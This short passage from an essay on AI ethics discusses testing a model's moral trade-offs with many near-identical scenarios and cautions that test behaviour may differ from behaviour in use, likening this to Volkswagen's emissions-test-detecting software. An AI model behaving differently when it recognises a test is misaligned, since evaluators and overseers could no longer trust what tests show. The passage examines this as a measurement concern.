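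Asscher and Musolesi suggest testing which balance a model strikes by giving it many similar scenarios that differ in one detail. This is much easier with a model than with people. McNamara and colleagues' experiment was too small to detect a moderate effect of ACM's code, but a company could put the same dilemmas to a model thousands of times, with and without a given clause in its training, and measure the difference precisely. The result would still be evidence only about behaviour in a test, which may differ from behaviour in use, as it did when Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised emissions tests.
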